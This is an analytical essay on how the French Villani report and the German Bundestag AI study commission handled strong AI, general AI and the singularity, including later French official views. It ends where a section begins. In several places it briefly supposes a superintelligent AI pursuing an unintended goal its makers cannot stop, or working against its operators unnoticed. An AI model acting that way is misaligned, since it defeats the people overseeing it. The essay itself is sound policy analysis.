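# Strong AI and the singularity in the French and German national AI inquiries, 2017–2020

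## The two inquiries and the terms they used

Between 2017 and 2020, France and Germany each held an official inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI). In France, the prime minister assigned the inquiry to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who delivered his report in March 2018. In Germany, the Bundestag, the federal parliament, set up a study commission of politicians and outside experts, which finished in October 2020. Both inquiries dealt mainly with data, jobs, research, industry and ethics. They also touched on the older idea that machines might one day match or far surpass people across the whole range of thinking, and that no one might then be able to control the changes that followed.

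British and American official texts of the same years also discussed that idea. Whether the French and German inquiries dismissed it, and did so more readily than the British and American texts, depends on exact wording and on terms that writers in all four countries used loosely.

### The Villani mission

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Villani his assignment on 8 September 2017. It ran until 8 March 2018, the full six months for which French electoral law lets a deputy combine a seat in parliament with a government mission. In the foreword to *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) described the job as heading a task force on AI strategy "for France and Europe". His role was to make recommendations to the government, which made the decisions.

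Villani had a small staff. The report's title page lists six people besides him: four from the French Digital Council (a government advisory body), a researcher from the national computer science institute INRIA and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. Ten more people assisted them. The task force started from existing French studies, including one by OPECST, the French parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. Its members travelled to ten cities abroad, including Palo Alto, Beijing and Haifa, and a non-profit group ran a website where the public could send in ideas. Villani counted hundreds of experts and thousands of citizens among the contributors.

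The report is about 150 pages long, and its six parts cover data-based economic policy, research, employment, ecology, ethics and inclusion. Villani wanted the state to concentrate on health, ecology, transport and defence. His main worry was dependence. He thought that American and Chinese investment far exceeded Europe's, that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects, and that they had to find their own course. He also included short stories by two science fiction authors, which is slightly odd because he harshly criticizes the fantasies surrounding AI in his introduction.

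### The German study commission

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a body in which members of the Bundestag and outside experts sit with equal standing. The parliament's handbook *Enquete-Kommissionen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2022) traces the institution to 1969 and says its purpose is to prepare decisions on large and difficult subjects. Under § 56 of the rules of procedure, the Bundestag may set one up, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. The motion must state the commission's task.

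The governing parties proposed the AI commission. In a decision of May 2018, which the Bavarian members of the Christian Democratic group put online (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018), they announced a motion for June. They said Germany should now take over "innovation leadership" in AI. The working title was then "social responsibility and economic potential". By the time the liberal FDP and the Left had joined as co-sponsors, the title also covered social and ecological potential.

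The commission's task was broad. The Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the federal government's reply to questions from Green members, reproduces two phrases from the motion, which called on the commission to draw up concrete proposals for political decision-makers and to name the need for state action at national, European and international level. According to an English summary of the final report by the German Bundestag (2020), the brief covered both existing and future effects of AI on society, a wording that sets no time limit.

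Every group in the Bundestag voted for the commission, according to *Wenn Maschinen denken* ("When machines think") in the parliament's weekly newspaper, *Das Parlament*. The Greens had wanted all sittings to be public, but the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted that down. Petra Sitte of the Left told the chamber that dealing with machines that may have comparatively human qualities was a question beyond everyday politics. In an editorial in the same issue, Jörg Biallas took up the fear, familiar from science fiction, that systems will develop themselves without human involvement and slip out of control. He did not dismiss it, writing that nobody needs much imagination to describe such scenarios that could endanger humanity.

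Sources disagree about the day on which all this happened. The German Bundestag summary has 26 June 2018, while the Bundesregierung has 28 June. Records from the time settle the matter for the later date:

- The Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), the stenographic record of Thursday 28 June, lists the motion, printed paper 19/2978, as item 5 of that day's agenda.
- A press release of 28 June, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), announces that the Bundestag set up the commission "today".
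- Das Parlament, in its issue of Monday 2 July, places the vote on the previous Thursday.

The other date is probably the day the motion went to print. The same four groups submitted a companion motion for a commission on vocational training. That motion, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), has the next number in the series and is dated 26 June.

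The commission held its first meeting on 27 September 2018, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Its 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 experts worked in six project groups, three at a time. The groups on business, government and health met from February to September 2019, followed by the groups on work, education and research, on mobility and on the media. Because of the pandemic, the commission then met by video and cancelled a planned trip to Russia and Finland.

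Two commission members, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the Social Democrat René Röspel, later compiled extracts from the report for union readers and counted 94 sittings of the commission and its project groups (Schröder and Röspel 2020). The final report, printed paper 19/23700, came out on 28 October 2020 and runs to about 800 pages. Its cross-cutting first part, the framework report (*Mantelbericht*), explains the terms, and the six project reports follow. The commission chose to clarify the term "AI" rather than define it, partly because some critics found the word too emotionally charged.

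The German commission's influence depended on others acting on its recommendations. Green members who questioned the government in 2020 complained that it had never taken up the recommendations of an earlier study commission on the internet. The government also adopted its national AI strategy in November 2018, about two months after the AI commission first met, so the commission could hope to affect only later revisions. By contrast, the French head of government had directly asked Villani to help prepare a strategy.

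The two formats also produced different kinds of text. One man signed the French report and could let his own tastes and temperament shape it. Thirty-eight people from six rival parties, universities, firms and unions had to agree on the German one, and those who did not could publish a dissenting vote (*Sondervotum*). They published 71, plus six replies. The German text therefore reflects what a majority would accept, and the dissenting votes show which passages members thought worth contesting.

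### Weak, strong and general AI

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak" and "strong" AI in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program has a mind and literally understands things.

Searle attacked the strong view with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he answers by following a rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the exchange. Searle argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols by rule, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the man, rulebook and room together, and philosophers still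 argue about it. Searle granted for the sake of argument that the answers were perfect, and disputed only whether a mind was behind them.

Later writers, especially in policy, shifted the meaning of these terms towards ability. Weak AI (German *schwache KI*) now usually means AI built for particular tasks, such as translating text or spotting tumours. Strong AI (*starke KI*, or *IA forte* in French) means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Some authors also require consciousness, as a reader of Searle would expect, and others don't. They often don't say which meaning they intend.

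General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual tasks that a person can do, whether or not it is conscious. It differs from strong AI as some authors define it, because they require consciousness. Suppose a firm replaces its entire office staff with one program that has no conscious experience. The program drafts contracts, does the accounts, learns Portuguese when a customer from Lisbon calls, and masters new kinds of work that nobody planned for. It is general AI, and the staff would lose their jobs whether or not it was conscious. Authors who require consciousness would not call it strong AI, and Searle would deny that it understands the contracts it drafts.

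This matters whenever an expert assures a parliament that machines will never be conscious. Even if the expert is right, someone might still be able to build the program in the example. Most of the practical worries, such as those about employment or control, depend far more on what a machine can do than on what it feels.

### Superintelligence and the singularity

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument for how it could arise in 1965, using the term "ultraintelligent machine". If a machine surpassed every human at all intellectual activities, it would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone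 would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument's weak point is the assumption that repeated improvements would lead to an explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that title. He worried that a machine much more intelligent than its makers, with a goal slightly different from the one they intended, could pursue that goal in ways they could neither foresee nor stop.

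The singularity is a supposed point at which self-improving machines make change too fast for people to foresee or control. The best-known early statement of the idea is a 1993 essay by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in a 2005 bestseller. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and predicted the singularity for 2045. He also expected people to merge with their machines, which ties his version to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. This is why European critics so often mention the singularity and transhumanism together.

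Each of these ideas requires a further assumption. General AI might arrive and then improve slowly, without an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence might arrive without humans merging with machines. A critic who shows that Kurzweil's curve proves nothing about 2045 has a good argument against Kurzweil, but has not refuted Good or Bostrom, and has certainly not shown that the office program is out of reach.

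### Four questions and five ways of setting the subject aside

An official report can answer four separate questions about AI of this kind: whether it is possible, when it might come, whether it would be dangerous, and whether policy should deal with it now. A "no" to one doesn't settle the rest, though people tend to treat it as if it did. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids although nobody expects a large one to hit soon, because a rare disaster can justify cheap preparation. Similarly, someone could think general AI is fifty years off and still want the state to fund research on controlling it. Someone else could expect it within ten years, think it harmless, and still want policy for the sake of the labour market.

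Most official texts set the subject aside in one of five ways instead of going through the questions one by one. The sample sentences in the table are invented.

| Way of setting the subject aside | A sentence of this kind | What the writer has claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Calling it impossible | "No computer will ever think." | An answer on possibility, which makes the other questions pointless if it is true |
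| Calling it distant | "Experts do not expect this for decades." | An answer on timing only |
| Calling it a myth | "The singularity is a Californian religion." | A judgement on the people who believe in it, with a hint that they are wrong |
| Excluding it from scope | "This inquiry deals with systems now in use." | An answer on what this one inquiry will cover |
| Silence | (none) | Nothing |

The term "myth" is ambiguous. A writer who uses it may mean that what it describes cannot happen, that it will not happen soon, or that companies profit from the story whether or not it is true. The third claim could be correct even if general AI were a year away. The word alone therefore does not show what the writer thinks about possibility or timing, and a fair reader has to look for an argument in the surrounding sentences.

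An inquiry that leaves strong AI out of its scope is not necessarily denying that strong AI is possible. But an exclusion usually comes with a reason, and that reason can itself be a claim. The German framework report, for instance, pairs its choice of subject with a judgement about how soon strong AI is likely. Readers can check that judgement against the evidence, and consider separately whether it was a good enough reason to leave the subject out.

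A report that doesn't mention strong AI or the singularity is the hardest kind to interpret. The subject may have seemed absurd, time may have run out, or nobody may have raised it. The omission means more in an 800-page report with a chapter on ethics and another on society, which had plenty of room for the subject, than in a short strategy paper about research funding, which had hardly any.

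## What the Villani report says about the singularity and general AI

Villani mentions the singularity in one sentence of his introduction, where he calls it a myth without defining it or arguing against it. Readers have to gather the rest of his view on machines with human-level ability from a passage on autonomous weapons, a short companion paper and two science fiction stories. The French text is the better source, because the English version departs from it in places that matter here.

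### The argument of the introduction

In the French original, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, Villani (2018) starts by describing AI as a research programme with one ambitious goal, to understand and reproduce human cognition. Taken literally, that goal is close to general AI. He leaves open whether anyone will reach it, and describes the field as a frontier that researchers keep pushing back. He notes that chess programs and online translators once counted as major advances but now seem ordinary.

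He then turns to imagination. In his account, wild and frightening fantasies have accompanied AI from the start, and have shaped how researchers as well as the public see the field. After that he comes to the recent success of machine learning, and from there his argument runs as follows:

1. New applications such as driverless cars and cancer detection feed new stories and fears, among them the omnipotence of AI, the "myth of Singularity" and transhumanism.
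2. The people who develop AI have taken up these ideas.
3. The political and economic heart of AI is still in Silicon Valley, which many European officials and firms see as a state of mind to copy.
4. California's dominance encourages the belief that technology can develop in only one way.
5. If private firms abroad decide what AI becomes, France and Europe can only jump on a moving train. Villani's examples are the French education ministry's agreement with Microsoft, and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American start-up with links to the CIA.

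This leads him to the "cybercolonies" and to his call for a more active state.

Villani's argument is about power and depends very little on the singularity. His points about Silicon Valley's influence and European dependence would hold even if nobody in California believed in the singularity, and Microsoft would still have had its agreement with the ministry. Villani also doesn't show that stories about the singularity helped any American company win a contract or an investor, which he would need to do to link those stories to American companies' power. Even if he had shown that the stories help companies sell themselves, this would not settle whether machines could improve themselves beyond human control.

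The translators made the passage sharper. In French, Villani wrote that developers have largely "taken up" certain "representations" (*ces représentations sont largement investies par ceux qui la développent*). In the English version, prominent actors "endorsed and promoted" certain "views". A company can take up an image without believing it, for instance because the image attracts engineers or money, but endorsing a view means saying that it is true. The English also opens the next sentence, about Silicon Valley, with "Indeed", which makes Silicon Valley's central position seem to support the claim about promotion. The French has no such connecting word. The end of the French sentence is also ambiguous. It can mean that the representations themselves help to shape AI, which would fit what Villani had written about fiction a page earlier.

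The English version therefore reads something like an accusation against Californian firms, and the French more like a loose remark about the culture around a technology, though both use the word "myth".

The introduction touches on only one of the four questions about AI of this kind, whether a singularity is possible. It calls the idea a "myth" without giving an argument, and it doesn't say when a singularity might come. Villani worries about dependence on foreign firms but doesn't discuss danger from the machines themselves. He seems to think policy shouldn't deal with the subject now, but readers have to infer this because he simply moves on.

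The French foreword contains a possible reason, in a passage missing from the English version. Villani explains that he wrote the report to advise the government, with a focus on action and effectiveness. He planned a second, more educational version for the general public, with more on the history of AI, the expectations around it and its "mysteries". Strong AI would have fitted well among the expectations and mysteries. This passage is the closest he comes to excluding strong AI from the report's scope, and it is much milder than calling the subject a myth.

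### Where the terms occur

The table covers the places where a reader would look first: the opening of the introduction (pages 9 to 11 in French, 3 to 7 in English) and the pages on auditing, control and governance in the ethics part (142 to 157 in French, 115 to 130 in English). The last column covers the whole of *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a short primer that the Villani mission issued in the same month as the report.

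| Term | French original | English version | Companion paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity (*Singularité*) | 1 (p. 10) | 1 (p. 5) | 0 |
| Transhumanism (*transhumanisme*) | 2 (pp. 10, 155) | 2 (pp. 5, 128) | 0 |
| Strong AI (*IA forte*) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| General AI (*IA générale*) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The French table of contents runs to four pages and lists individual recommendations. It has no heading on any of these subjects either.

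The second mention of transhumanism has a quite different tone. Villani proposed a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI, modelled on the one France has had for the life and health sciences since 1983. He suggested that the two committees could issue joint opinions where their fields meet, for example on transhumanism, biohacking and the use of AI on health data. So he considered transhumanism real enough for official ethical advice. The grammar of the list in the introduction leaves it unclear whether "myth" covers transhumanism or only the singularity, but this proposal suggests that it probably covers only the singularity.

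Villani wanted the new committee to think about the long term as well as industry's immediate needs, and to be free to take up any subject within its field. Its members could have chosen to look into strong AI, but he didn't ask them to.

### What "control" means in the ethics part

The report uses the word "control" often and in several senses. In the introduction, Villani warns that the leading countries will control the systems that other countries depend on. The third part is about controlling the effects of AI on jobs. The heading that sounds most relevant to the singularity and general AI is "How Do We Stay in Control?" in the fifth part, on ethics.

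The French heading, *Comment garder la main ?*, is an idiom for keeping the upper hand. Villani cites a December 2017 report on the ethics of algorithms by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which uses the same idiom in its title. The text under the heading covers prediction software and weapons. It starts with banks that estimate whether borrowers will default and an Australian border agency that has scored foreign passengers for terrorist risk since 2013, then moves on to the police and the courts.

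Villani cites a 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a prisoner would reoffend. ProPublica found that it overestimated the risk for Black prisoners twice as often as for white ones. Villani also worries about how such programs influence the people who use them. A judge can easily follow the program's advice to keep someone in prison, but a judge who wants to release that person has to study the file and then defend a "discretionary" decision. A police officer who would rather not follow the patrol route on the screen faces the same difficulty. Villani expects that people will eventually bring their decisions into line with the average, and that it will become hard to say who is responsible for them. He acknowledges that the software doesn't get tired, whereas judges sometimes free fewer prisoners at the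 end of the day than in the morning.

This is a good description of how people can lose control to machines that have no will, general ability or plans. The remedies address that problem by telling citizens about their right to an explanation and to legal redress, making sure that a human is answerable at every stage, and deciding now whether there are areas in which machines should never replace human judgement. These remedies don't depend on how capable the machines are, so most of them would still apply to a general AI. But they wouldn't be enough for a machine that works against its operators' intentions without their noticing.

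In an earlier passage on audits, Villani comes closer to that problem. He admits that nobody can yet guarantee in advance how a learning system will behave, because formal certification of such systems is still a research topic. He proposes inspecting them afterwards. Sworn experts would, for example, send a recruitment site many invented CVs and check whether men and women with the same careers got the same offers. He also wants France to fund research on AI systems that can explain their decisions, similar to a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Inspection afterwards makes sense for a recruitment site, because a court can compensate the rejected applicants. Bostrom worried about a system whose first serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it. Villani identifies the technical gap behind that worry, but considers it only for systems whose mistakes people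 can repair.

The report comes closest to a forecast in its discussion of autonomous weapons. Villani proposed ranking weapons by autonomy, as engineers rank cars from 0 (a person does everything) to 5 (the car performs about as well as a person). One advantage would be calmer debates. The equivalent of level 5 would be a human-like capacity to deal with any situation. This level seems to worry the public most, but Villani says it would require a technological breakthrough that hasn't happened yet and that many experts consider "encore lointaine et peu crédible" (still distant and not very credible). The English version has "a long way off and very unlikely", which is closer to a statement about probability than about credibility.

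The passage refers to many experts but names none of them and cites no survey. Its comparison with cars also confuses the ability to work in many places with the ability to do many kinds of task. A level 5 car has to drive anywhere a person could, but it doesn't have to draft contracts or learn a language. A weapon that can navigate any battlefield may or may not need general AI, and the scale doesn't settle which. If it doesn't need general AI, experts' doubts about human-like adaptability are a poor reason to tell the public to worry less about weapons.

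His practical proposals were more careful than that remark in brackets. He describes French policy as leaving responsibility for lethal force with a human. He suggested that France study periodic reviews for weapons that keep learning, and ways for operators to abort a mission or destroy a weapon remotely. He also wanted a permanent observatory to watch for the spread of autonomous weapons. The English translation loses his warning that almost anyone could make improvised weapons (*armes de fortune*). In French, he writes that anyone with a grounding in AI could make them, and that once an algorithm can detect something and trigger a digital response, making that response physical adds no complexity. In English, the improvised weapons become "weapons for the arms trade", and the extra complexity "serves no purpose".

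### The companion paper on strong AI

The Villani mission used the terms weak and strong AI only in the companion paper, which defines weak AI as AI that can perform one limited task. For example, a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs will answer "cat" or "dog" even when someone shows it a human face. Strong AI is "able to match and even outperform human capabilities in all fields". This definition doesn't involve consciousness, so Searle's objection doesn't apply to it, but it is very demanding. A system that could do most office work but was very bad at plumbing would not meet it, and a system that outperformed people in every field would already be a superintelligence. The scheme has no term for general AI, which falls between weak and strong AI.

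The paper gives clearer answers than the report. In it, the mission wrote that no human activity seems out of reach for AI, including learning, reasoning, socializing and creativity. This is hard to reconcile with the word "myth", unless the myth is only about speed or about what happens after machines catch up. The mission also wrote that "we are still very far" from a machine that can do all this, and that one is "highly unlikely anytime soon". It took no position on the danger, but observed that experts and ordinary citizens debate the matter passionately, that science fiction is full of such arguments, and that earlier technologies caused similar fears.

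That last part is weak reasoning about danger. People have feared many technologies that turned out fine and some that didn't, and knowing that a fear is familiar doesn't help anyone tell the two apart.

As evidence for its view on timing, the mission offered only the suggestion that unconvinced readers have a short conversation with the most advanced chatbot. In early 2018 this was a fair test of what chatbots could do, but much weaker evidence about how soon they might improve. Villani had some reason to be careful about this, since he admitted in the foreword that he had deeply underestimated AI, like many mathematicians who began their careers in the 1990s, because it was producing few results at the time. He wrote that the progress of the 2010s had astonished him.

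The mission was ambivalent about whether policy should deal with the subject now. It acknowledged that people were already urging policymakers to consider the fundamental questions, especially because some projections showed dramatic effects on employment. But it said this was tricky for regulators, who have little experience with such speculative topics, and did not suggest how they might gain it.

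### Fiction in the report, and two critics

The report includes short stories, which fits the weight Villani put on fiction. He thought that fiction sometimes guides the long-term aims of AI research, and that the alliance between fiction and science is probably the essence of what people call AI. His examples are the films *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Blade Runner* and *Her*, which are all about machines with general abilities. If films like these influence what researchers try to build, then general AI is one of their aims, and an inquiry into AI strategy had a reason to find out how much progress they had made, though Villani did not draw this conclusion.

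The journalist and essayist Kyrou (2018) read the stories closely in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*. In the first, by Anne-Caroline Paucot, a happy couple falls out while ordering dinner. The robot pizza seller has access to their data and refuses the woman a Mexican pizza because chilli is bad for her haemorrhoids. If she insists, her insurance will cost 30% more. Customers who insult the machine face an automatic legal complaint. The story is about weak AI and describes the same slow loss of freedom as the passage on judges.

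The second story, by Olivier Paquet, is set on the island of Oléron, off the Atlantic coast. The heroine has an artificial cat that learns by itself, stores her personal data and connects to implants in the trees, while swarms of simple drones help with pollination. A "SuperBrain Project" runs in the background, and its researchers let an AI develop without steering it, like parents watching a child from a distance. The characters mock the project as useless, a toy for researchers. The report therefore contains an open-ended AI of roughly the kind that Good and Vinge had in mind, but in a work of fiction. Kyrou took the story's message to be that Europe should invent an ecological vision of connected AI to set against the Californian dream of a superintelligence that overtakes people.

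He thought the SuperBrain Project was probably modelled on Google Brain, one of Google's research teams. In late 2017 a news site had reported that the team's AI could generate other AIs and had produced a "child" that beat its human-designed counterparts. That result is slightly relevant to Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Kyrou answered it with the work of the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whose book *Le mythe de la Singularité* came out in February 2017, a year before Villani used the same phrase. Ganascia distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A machine is autonomous in the technical sense if it senses, decides and acts without human intervention. It would be autonomous in the philosophical sense only if it could set its own rules and purposes. Google's systems couldn't, because a person chose the criterion they had to optimize and they had no means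 of changing it.

This argument would have strengthened Villani's introduction. It counters the idea that such a program is a newborn creature with a will of its own, but it is less effective against Bostrom, whose scenario does not require the machine to choose its own goal.

Kyrou's main complaint was that Villani never explained how fantasies about AI actually influence the industry, so he tried to supply examples himself. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, said in the early 2000s that the ultimate search engine would be as intelligent as people, or more so. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012. Elon Musk justified Neuralink, his company for linking brains to computers, by predicting that machines would leave people in the position of house pets. These examples are better evidence than anything in Villani's own text for his claim that prominent people in AI had taken up such ideas. But these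 people clearly disagreed about the danger, and in 2017 Mark Zuckerberg publicly called Musk's apocalyptic scenarios irresponsible. Kyrou believed that the two men still shared an underlying faith in technological superpowers. He left open whether such talk was naive or calculated.

The artist Grégory Chatonsky made a similar complaint in *(Artificial) intelligence without imagination*. He wrote that Villani recognized the importance of science fiction and the imaginary but drew "no practical consequences from it". Chatonsky saw AI as partly a product of literature, art and images, and thought American companies had understood that people adopt what they desire rather than what is useful. He found no policy for art in the report, only a five-year industrial plan, although its title was about giving meaning to AI. He pointed out that French public works traditionally set aside 1% of their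 budgets for culture.

Both critics accepted that fiction drives the field, and blamed Villani for doing too little with the idea. Neither objected that he had called the singularity a myth without giving reasons. Kyrou was harsher about the singularity than Villani was, but conceded that what had been impossible yesterday was starting to seem conceivable, if only in the very long term.

### French official views after ChatGPT

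Villani gave no date or probability for strong AI, so nobody can score his judgement as a forecast. Whether "very far" and "highly unlikely anytime soon" turn out to be right depends on how many years they cover. But anyone can repeat the chatbot test. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than five years after the mission recommended a short chat as proof, and such a chat no longer settles the question.

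In an interview with *CDscope*, a magazine of the French public investment body Caisse des Dépôts, Villani conceded that ChatGPT's answers are impressively good and relevant. He still denied that it is intelligent, but on new grounds. He argued that an intelligent being thinks and draws on its experience and sensations, while ChatGPT has no consciousness, unconscious or will. He described it as a mathematical function that returns an output for each input and exists only to answer questions, whereas people have thoughts even when no one asks them anything.

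In 2018 the mission based its case on what chatbots could not do, but by the time of this interview Villani based his on what they are. His argument resembles Searle's, and it does not settle the practical questions. He had already been moving in this direction in an interview with the Hong Kong news outlet HK01, *Cédric Villani:人類與機器的錯亂關係還會維持【AI大神說】* (roughly, "the confused relationship between humans and machines will continue"). There he called AI a stupid machine built on statistics and correlations, which can locate a cancer without knowing what cancer means. But he added that it works, and that translation software had improved by giving up clever theories of grammar and meaning for automatic copying. He found that rather troubling for human intelligence. It is also a reason to doubt that a lack of understanding limits performance.

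Villani's view of AI's promoters hardly changed, though he expressed it more rudely. In *CDscope*, he described madmen chasing billions, who claim one day that AI will destroy humanity and the next that it will turn people into gods. The risks he put first were the enslavement of people by other people, dependence on tools that have become indispensable, and young people giving up their studies. But he was much less sure about the future than the mission had been. He said that AI keeps developing in directions nobody expected, sometimes to the amazement of specialists, and that nobody knows where it will lead.

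Official bodies also changed their position, though cautiously. In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission published *AI* (2024), a set of recommendations to the government. The commission rejected "horror scenarios" and wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Unlike the word "myth", that claim is limited to existing systems. The commission also wrote that AI would not replace humans "in the coming years", but warned against underestimating the long-term effects. The opening chapter, "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", consists of twelve questions. The last, which gets about two pages, is whether to prepare for an AI that is smarter than people. Villani's table of contents had no such question. The commission also recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits.

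In November 2024, OPECST, the parliamentary technology office, returned to the subject in a report on generative AI, *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024). Its summary mentions the strong presence of AI in science fiction, and the Assemblée nationale's minutes of an OPECST meeting that month record the view, which Villani had also held, that cultural representations can influence the technology as well as how society perceives it. The rapporteurs borrowed a line from Marie Curie to urge people to understand AI rather than fear it. Outside government, Pajot (2024), writing for the think tank IFRI, still listed the "myth of the singularity" and the risk of human extinction among the narratives that influence AI and its regulation.

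In 2025, seven years after the Villani report, the national training body for local government staff reprinted pages 9 to 12 of it in a four-hour economics exam for future senior administrators (CNFPT, *3ème concours d'administrateur territorial*, 2025). Those pages include the passage on the "myth of the Singularity", though the reprint doesn't show that the examiners agreed with it. The same year, the national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), ranked Villani's recommendations by how far the state had adopted them. It found that the first phase of the French strategy had covered only some of the issues he had identified. The audit could not assess his view of general AI because he made no recommendation about it.

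The clearest change is in what French parliamentarians now say about the pace of AI development. At an OPECST hearing in the 2025–2026 session, the opening speaker said that some developments were arriving faster than members had imagined. Only three years after the first chatbots like ChatGPT, people were already talking about a third revolution in AI, with reasoning models and "world models" that might replace the language models behind those chatbots. The remark does not commit OPECST to a position on general AI, but it does show that its members by then had reason to doubt their own estimates of how far away a development was.

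## What the German report says about strong AI

Unlike Villani in his introduction, the German study commission gave a reason for concentrating on weak AI. It appears in a few sentences on page 50 of printed paper 19/23700, in the framework report's chapter on the use and quality of AI systems. The wording discussed below comes from Schröder and Röspel's collection for union readers, which reprints these sentences unaltered, with page references.

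### The passage on page 50

| What the commission wrote, in translation | Which of the four questions it bears on |
|---|---|
| Today no AI system comes even close to human abilities. | None directly, since it describes the technology of 2020 |
| Scientists dispute how close AI systems can come to these abilities at all. | Possibility, which the commission left open |
| It is held to be very unlikely that "such a development" is imminent in the short or medium term. | Timing |
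| The commission's work therefore focuses on weak AI systems that are already in use, or whose use within the next few years seems realistic. | Whether policy should deal with it now, but only for this one inquiry |

The passage contains nothing on the fourth question, danger.

The commission reported a dispute over whether strong AI is possible and took no side, so it was more careful than Villani, who wrote of a "myth". The dispute is also about degree, since the commission referred to how close machines can come to human abilities. This wording allows for machines that do most, but never all, of what people do.

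The sentence on timing is weaker. It begins with *es gilt als* ("it is held to be") but doesn't name anyone who holds the view, and it gives no number of years for "short or medium term". The reprint omits the commission's own footnotes, so it doesn't show whether the claim was based on a survey, a single expert or nothing.

It is also unclear exactly what the commission thought so unlikely. "Such a development" refers to the previous sentence, which is about AI systems coming close to human abilities, a lower standard than matching them. Read literally, the passage means the commission expected that machines would not even come close for some time. The commission may well have meant full strong AI, but neither excerpt from page 50 contains that term.

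In the claim about the present, "human abilities" must mean the whole range of them. The German Bundestag's English summary notes that computers have long played chess better than people, so the claim would have been false decades before the commission met if it referred to any single ability.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The last sentence includes "therefore" (*daher*), so the commission presented its focus as a consequence of what came before. Schröder and Röspel print the passage as two separately referenced excerpts, and the commission may have written something between them that also supported the conclusion. As reprinted, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that an inquiry should concentrate on what is likely to happen soon.

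That premise is defensible. A summary by the commission's group on work, education and research, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), put the share of German companies using AI in 2020 at only 6%. The business group cited a study for the economics ministry in which 75% of companies said AI was not relevant to them. The commission had to advise lawmakers on this economy, which gave it enough to cover without strong AI. It also described weak AI only as its "focus" (*im Fokus*), which did not rule out discussing strong AI.

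But the premise fails for anything that takes longer to prepare for than to arrive. Training safety researchers or agreeing on international rules can easily take ten years. The commission was willing to look that far ahead to describe a future it wanted. Its business group described a Germany of 2030 in which companies use AI successfully and training has enabled people to understand and control the systems. If that description was worth writing for industrial policy, so was a page on what to do if the forecast turned out wrong. The passage on page 50 sets no review date and lists no signs to watch for, though adding them would have taken little effort.

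The commission's description of AI would cover general AI, so it isn't the source of the restriction to weak AI. On page 48, the commission described AI systems as intelligent systems of hardware or software, designed by humans, that aim to solve complex problems and tasks. The office program that drafts contracts and learns Portuguese would qualify. Taken literally, the description would exclude I. J. Good's later generations of machines, because other machines would have designed them, but probably nobody on the commission had that in mind.

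The commission also described why learning systems are hard to control. People set a system's initial configuration, but the system then adapts how it works through training on data, and its behaviour is often hard for people to follow. Bostrom's worry starts from the same observation, but he applied it to machines more capable than their makers rather than to those on the market, which were the commission's subject.

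### The warning about "learning" and "judging"

The commission returned to the distinction between weak and strong AI in its ethics chapter. It treated "learning", "judging" and "acting" as metaphors when applied to "(weak!)" AI, and warned readers not to expect of such systems what they would expect of a person who learns or judges. It considered careful language part of the ethics of the technology.

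The warning is sensible, because a bank employee who hears that a program has "judged" a loan application may assume that it weighed the applicant's circumstances, when it only compared some figures with those of earlier customers. The employee might then check the result less carefully. The commission also wrote that machines can do more and more and are entering human domains, but do not become more responsible, because only a person can bear responsibility.

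This argument is about who should answer for a decision and has no bearing on how good machines might become. A chess program can win without "wanting" to in the way a person does. Someone who heeds the commission's warning will avoid overestimating what goes on inside a system but may underestimate what it can do.

The commission thought AI systems had an exaggerated reputation for being all-powerful and unfathomable. It blamed a lack of transparency, technology that is hard to understand, and too little information about the rules and social context in which the systems work. Villani had blamed stories and Silicon Valley for much the same reputation. The German explanation suggests a practical remedy, since companies can publish more about their systems. The commission said openly that one purpose of ethical principles was to promote acceptance, which it saw as a condition for the prosperity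 it hoped AI would bring.

In a related remark, the English summary calls AI systems a powerful tool "but ultimately just a tool". In context, the commission meant that AI can help to carry out policies, but parliament and government still have to find the political solutions. The remark does not answer the question about danger, since it does not address whether AI could act against its user. The summary also states that halting the change AI brings is neither possible nor sensible, and that the task is to shape it.

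### Risk by application

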